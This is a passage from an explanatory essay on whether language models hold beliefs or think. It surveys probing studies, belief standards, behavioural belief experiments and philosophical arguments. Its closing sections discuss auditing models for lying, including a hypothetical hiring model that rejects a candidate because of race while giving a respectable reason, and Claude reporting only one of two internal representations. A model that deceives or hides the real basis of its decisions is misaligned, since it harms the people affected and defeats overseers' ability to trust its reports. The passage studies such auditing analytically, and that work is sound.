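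Harding suggests that if two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, and no intervention changes information about one without changing information about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. A similar problem arises for animals. Toads eat flies, but their behaviour alone doesn't settle whether their perception is about food or about small, dark, moving things.

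## Whether representing amounts to thinking: belief, rationality and the choice of word

Even if the spider direction represents spiders, a model in which it is active needn't believe anything, because "spider" by itself is neither true nor false. To believe something is to take a whole proposition to be true, such as that spiders have eight legs. People can also hope or fear that a proposition is true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. To show that a network has thoughts of this kind, researchers would have to find propositions in it as well as concepts, and work out which attitude it takes to them.

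### From concepts to propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that understanding a model takes more than knowing its concepts. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The model's attitude towards what it represents also matters. A bank's model might believe that lenders often refuse loans to people from a certain group, or it might have that outcome as a goal.

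Some attitudes are active at a given moment, while others persist in the background. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations would encode the active attitudes, which he calls occurrent, and its weights the background ones.

He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system lists a model's attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log couldn't be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless other statements of this kind. A useful log would include only the active or most important attitudes.

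Existing methods could contribute to a log like this, but each has limits. A probe can test for a whole proposition, such as "there is a black disc on e4", but researchers need a new probe for each proposition and must know when it is true, which is easy in Othello but hard almost everywhere else. It is also unclear how to build probes for goals. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of propositions in advance, but it mostly finds concepts. If "Australia" and "hot" are both active, the model may or may not be representing Australia as hot. Some features may not be concepts at all. Chalmers points out that a feature for flattery could reflect a tendency to flatter, which a person can have without thinking about flattery. Written reasoning consists of whole sentences, but it is often incomplete or unfaithful.

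Feng and colleagues (2024) found a way to combine concepts into simple propositions. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Japan. A list of active concepts would be the same if they had swapped countries. But if part of each activation serves as a tag, with the value 0.8 for Greg and Italy and −0.6 for Anna and Japan, a probe can match each person with the right country. Feng and colleagues' probes first find the names and countries, then use shared values like these to pair them. The method works only for kinds of facts that researchers choose in advance. It also doesn't show the model's attitude to a proposition, such as whether the model accepts what the text says.

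### Four standards for a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. This doesn't work well with a language model, which can't receive money and may not care about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They give four standards for judging whether something found this way qualifies as a representation of belief.

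| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The candidate is mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is in Italy" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when the wording does | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | It works for cities but not for numbers |
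| Use | The model's output depends on it in a way that suits a belief | Changing it from true to false makes no difference to what the model does |

A candidate can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs would help explain why a model succeeds. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model kept track of truth differently for each subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could find them with a single method.

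Use is the hardest standard to test. If an edit changes a plural subject to a singular one, the verb should change too. The expected effect of changing a belief is less clear, because it depends on the model's other beliefs and its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest simple cases, such as marking "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If the edit changed a belief, the model should stop recommending the umbrella.

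### The search for a truth direction

Early attempts to find such a marker each relied on a single standard. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on activations from sentences labelled true or false, and the probes did very well on new sentences of the same kind. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences was negated. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about the level of guessing.

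A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 if the two places in the sentence belong together and −1 if they don't.

| Sentence | True? | Activation | Reading along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | No | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 |
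| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two kinds of sentence could learn the direction (1, 1), which would classify all of those sentences correctly but do no better than chance on the negated ones. If it learned the second entry alone, it would get every negated sentence wrong. In this example, adding negated sentences to the training data would make the probe learn the first entry. The real probes still did badly after some training on other negated sentences, so a gap in the training data does not fully explain their failure.

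Burns and colleagues (2022) relied on coherence instead. They trained a probe without telling it which sentences were true. For a sentence *S* and its negation, the training reduced

(p(S) + p(not S) − 1)² + min(p(S), p(not S))².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. It adds 0.25 to the total when both probabilities are 0.5, compared with 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

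This method lets researchers use sentences whose truth nobody knows, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even", because either the sentence or its negation must be true. But properties other than truth can also satisfy coherence. "Most Westerners believe this" usually holds for a sentence or its negation but not both, so a probe for popular opinion could score as well as a probe for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method, too, was unreliable when sentences contained negations.

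Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the directions that separate true from false sentences of different types. The direction for statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements about cities. One of their explanations is that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the difference as weak evidence against a uniform representation of truth, since better methods might find a common pattern that simple probes miss.

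Marks and Tegmark also changed activations along these directions while a model judged whether statements were true, and could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence of a truth representation than a probe's accuracy. But an edit that made the model more likely to write "True" could have a similar effect, so the question about the umbrella would be a better test, because the model can answer it without saying whether the sentence is true.

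### Paris or New York?

A more recent experiment tracked two competing answers while a model was reasoning. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with misleading information, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They varied the source of the claim, from an encyclopedia to an anonymous Reddit post, and sometimes told the model whether to trust the user or its own knowledge.

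To test whether an activation carried "Paris", the researchers put it into a separate run of the model in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The activation scored 1 if the model then mentioned Paris and 0 if it didn't. A concept's Belief Dominance is its average score over every layer and every token of the reasoning. For example, 100 tokens of reasoning in an 80-layer model produce 8,000 activations. If 2,400 of them make the model mention Paris and 1,600 make it mention New York, the scores are 0.3 and 0.2.

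The misleading claims and the instructions changed these scores, and the scores predicted the final answer. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened one candidate inside the model, the model chose it in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. These results are good evidence that the models use the concepts to choose an answer.

Calling the concepts beliefs is more questionable. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that emerges in response to an input and guides what follows, so "New York" would count. But a model can represent New York while rejecting the claim that it is the capital of France. Averaging over the whole answer reduces the effect of a brief mention, though a long explanation of why the answer isn't New York could still raise the concept's score. Strengthening the concept might also just make the model more likely to produce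 the words "New York". The experiment meets much of the use standard for concepts, but it doesn't close the gap Chalmers identifies between a concept and a proposition.

The models could also learn from examples to predict which of their own "beliefs" was dominant, often well above chance. Singh and colleagues criticised tests of this kind because a model may be able to predict the labels from the text without using its internal states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report a causal check, which makes this explanation less likely, but the concepts are still not propositions.

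### One number behind sixteen answers

Another approach is to ask whether a model behaves as if it had a belief, whatever is going on inside. Smolin and Wilder (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models had to consider whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

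For every case, they asked for 16 answers, including a probability, a rating and various decisions. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A model might be told to order a kidney test if the probability of disease was above 20 percent, or to decide on the test by treating a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary one. Or it might be offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. A model that puts the probability at 25 percent should order the test and take the bet. If it orders the test when the threshold is 33 percent but not when it is 20 percent, no single degree of belief can explain both answers.

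Smolin and Wilder tried to predict each model's answers from one number per case, *z*, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability *p* of a yes follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·[ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(t / (1 − t))].

Here *t* is the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the answers change around *t*. If *t* is 0.2 and β is 3, a model whose degree of belief is 0.25 answers yes about 70 percent of the time, and one whose degree of belief is 0.1 does so about 8 percent.

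They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The formula also worked on subjects and wordings not used to fit it, though again much better for the strongest models. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive benefit of using all its other answers. Wording also affected weaker models more, and they often needed a higher degree of belief before they would take a bet.

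It is less clear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several different chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the chains of reasoning. The belief seems to belong partly to the weights and partly to the particular run. Chalmers compares answers that depend on the prompt to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief but perhaps has one in some contexts.

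This is the best behavioural evidence so far that belief is a useful description of advanced models, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no question. It is weaker evidence that they really have beliefs, because a simple medical calculator that computes a risk and compares it with an adjustable threshold would pass the same test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

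### Dennett's intentional stance

Whether the calculator is a problem depends on whether belief requires anything beyond predictable behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it didn't. People can predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or its program, but assuming that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move is usually easier. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, a system is a believer if people can use this stance to predict its behaviour reliably and in detail.

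Dennett would answer that the calculator has beliefs only in a very thin sense, because the intentional stance helps us predict little about it that we can't predict just as easily from its formula. Nobody has a simple formula for a large language model, and an explanation in terms of beliefs can cover many different tasks. On this view, the calculator and a person differ in degree, and language models fall somewhere in between.

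Chalmers places Dennett in a broadly behaviourist tradition that has lost ground to theories that also consider a system's internal workings. The counting and comparing networks show why those workings might matter. Someone who took the intentional stance and saw only the four original inputs would treat the networks alike, although they differ on other inputs. Dennett could rightly reply that answers to other inputs are behaviour too, but nobody can try every input to a language model, and internal evidence helps to predict what it will do on inputs that haven't been tried.

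### Does a thinker have to be rational?

The intentional stance works by assuming that a system is rational, and the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models aren't. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give an argument with two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

If both are true, ChatGPT doesn't think. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if it responds correctly to its evidence, so that most of its conclusions follow from its other beliefs or gain support from them. On their view, a thinker can make mistakes, but if none of a system's supposed beliefs ever supported another, it would be better to conclude that the system wasn't thinking at all.

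For the second premise, they argue that ChatGPT's evidence would be about patterns of words, while its conclusions would be about the world. It would be like inferring that Canberra is the capital of Australia from the fact that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is". This seems too quick. People's sentences are some evidence about what they describe, so the inference isn't always bad. The premise also assumes that a model's internal states are only about words, and theories of content disagree about whether they are.

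Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, dispute the first premise instead. They argue that a system is irrational, in the relevant sense, only if it makes incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and making inferences is a kind of thinking, so an irrational system thinks. They compare this to a teacher who finds a mistake in a student's maths and concludes that the student reasoned badly, rather than not at all.

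The teacher knows that the student can usually reason, so the comparison is less convincing for a system that never gets anything right. But Gottlieb and colleagues also describe a mind with a bad rule built in. It always concludes "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet". It would regularly be wrong, but it would be following a rule about the form of its beliefs, which is hard to describe as anything but inference. The example shows that bad reasoning is possible without good reasoning. Someone sympathetic to Stoljar and Zhang could still ask what would justify attributing those beliefs to the system.

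### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they only associate, rather than reason badly. In an association, one thought brings up another because the two are linked, as "Paris" may bring "France" to mind. The link contains no claim about how Paris and France are related and involves no rule of logic.

One proposal distinguishes associations from inferences by how people can change them. Learning that a dish didn't cause an illness may not stop its smell from making someone feel sick, because the association doesn't respond to reasons. It fades after enough harmless encounters with the dish, which psychologists call extinction, or after repeated pairing with something pleasant, a form of counterconditioning. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that people can change a language model's thinking only through extinction and counterconditioning.

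| Way of changing a model | How Gottlieb and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|
| More training on text | Extinction: if "furiously" rarely follows "sleep" in the new text, the link weakens |
| Training on people's ratings | Counterconditioning: low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question" |
| Changing how randomly it picks words | Neither, because this doesn't target any particular link |
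| Giving it information in a conversation | Not a response to reasons, because its weights stay fixed |

The first two rows describe how training changes a model but not what the model learns. The network that adds by rotation also learned from repeated corrections. That training resembles extinction in procedure, but the method the network learned works much more like a rule than a link between two thoughts.

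The last row is the most important, because people seem to give models reasons all the time. For example, a model told that Baltimore isn't in Texas will stop writing that Baltimore is the Texan capital. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a thinker can act for a reason only by believing it. They place a model's beliefs in its weights, so on their view it can't acquire a new belief during a conversation. But they also count active judgements as thoughts, and on Chalmers's account a network would encode these in its activations, which change with every message. If a judgement can serve as a reason, then a model can gain a new reason during a conversation.

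They also admit that some learning within a conversation doesn't look much like association. For example, given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can infer that 4 goes with 9. Negation is another difficulty for their view. "Paris" and "France" are as closely linked in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France", so that link alone can't explain how a model classifies one as false and the other as true, though a more complex set of associations might. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is easier to explain by association, because "ant" could be linked to six as directly as "spider" is to eight.

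### Shanahan's advice

In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan advised caution in describing these systems with words such as "knows" and "believes". He argued that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow the question in a vast collection of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions, but this doesn't mean that the model knows who first walked on the Moon.

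Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a model might track the truth because that helps it predict words, so Shanahan's argument looks like another case of the redescription fallacy.

The reply doesn't answer everything that Shanahan says. He doesn't object to the intentional stance as a convenient shorthand, and he distinguishes a bare language model from a larger system built around it. He worries that a model's fluent language makes it easy to forget that words like "believes" are shorthand. He also thinks that having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from it. A bare model can't look anything up, but the objection is weaker for a system that searches the web or runs a program and changes its answer according to the result.

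### Is "thought" the right word?

One argument for keeping words such as "belief" and "thought" is that they let people predict what a capable model will decide in an unfamiliar case, as Smolin and Wilder found. Chalmers adds that a complete description of a model's computation might predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs or goals, but it would be very hard to understand and wouldn't give the model's reasons.

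Safety auditors also need a way to say what they are looking for. A false answer is a lie, rather than a mistake, only if the model represents it as false and gives it anyway. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a test of honesty in language models, assumes that researchers can find out what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates. It could reject someone because of race and give a respectable reason, so an auditor would want to know what the decision actually depended on.

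The words also suggest things that experiments haven't shown, such as a single believer behind everything a model says, as people expect of a person. A model's truth directions for different types of statement may not match, and its degree of belief can depend on which chain of reasoning it happened to write. Claude also represented the length of a line in two ways and reported only one of them.

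The word "thought" also suggests awareness, since in everyday use a thought is usually something that a person is aware of having. Some philosophers accept unconscious thoughts, and Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious, but readers of a headline about an AI's thoughts may not. Such words can also make a model's statements about itself seem sincere. When Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, it may have been repeating how people explain addition, with no access to its own method. But readers who are told that Claude "thinks" in one way and describes its thinking in another may naturally suspect a lie.

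Chalmers offers a compromise based on what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70, although few people would say it believes or wants anything. Researchers could study a model's representations, probabilities and goals in this sense without deciding whether they are mental states.

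Most audits would not require showing that a model is conscious. To establish deception, for example, an auditor could test whether the model represents a claim as false, whether it makes the claim anyway, and whether it does so because this serves a goal that depends on misleading someone.

More neutral wording also makes it easier to see how far the evidence goes. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own sum instead of the rigged tool's, we can fairly say that the model had computed at least part of the answer in advance and that this computation influenced what it wrote. Saying that the model thought the tool was wrong and decided not to mention the error would also attribute a belief and an intention to it, and the attribution graph is not enough to establish either.
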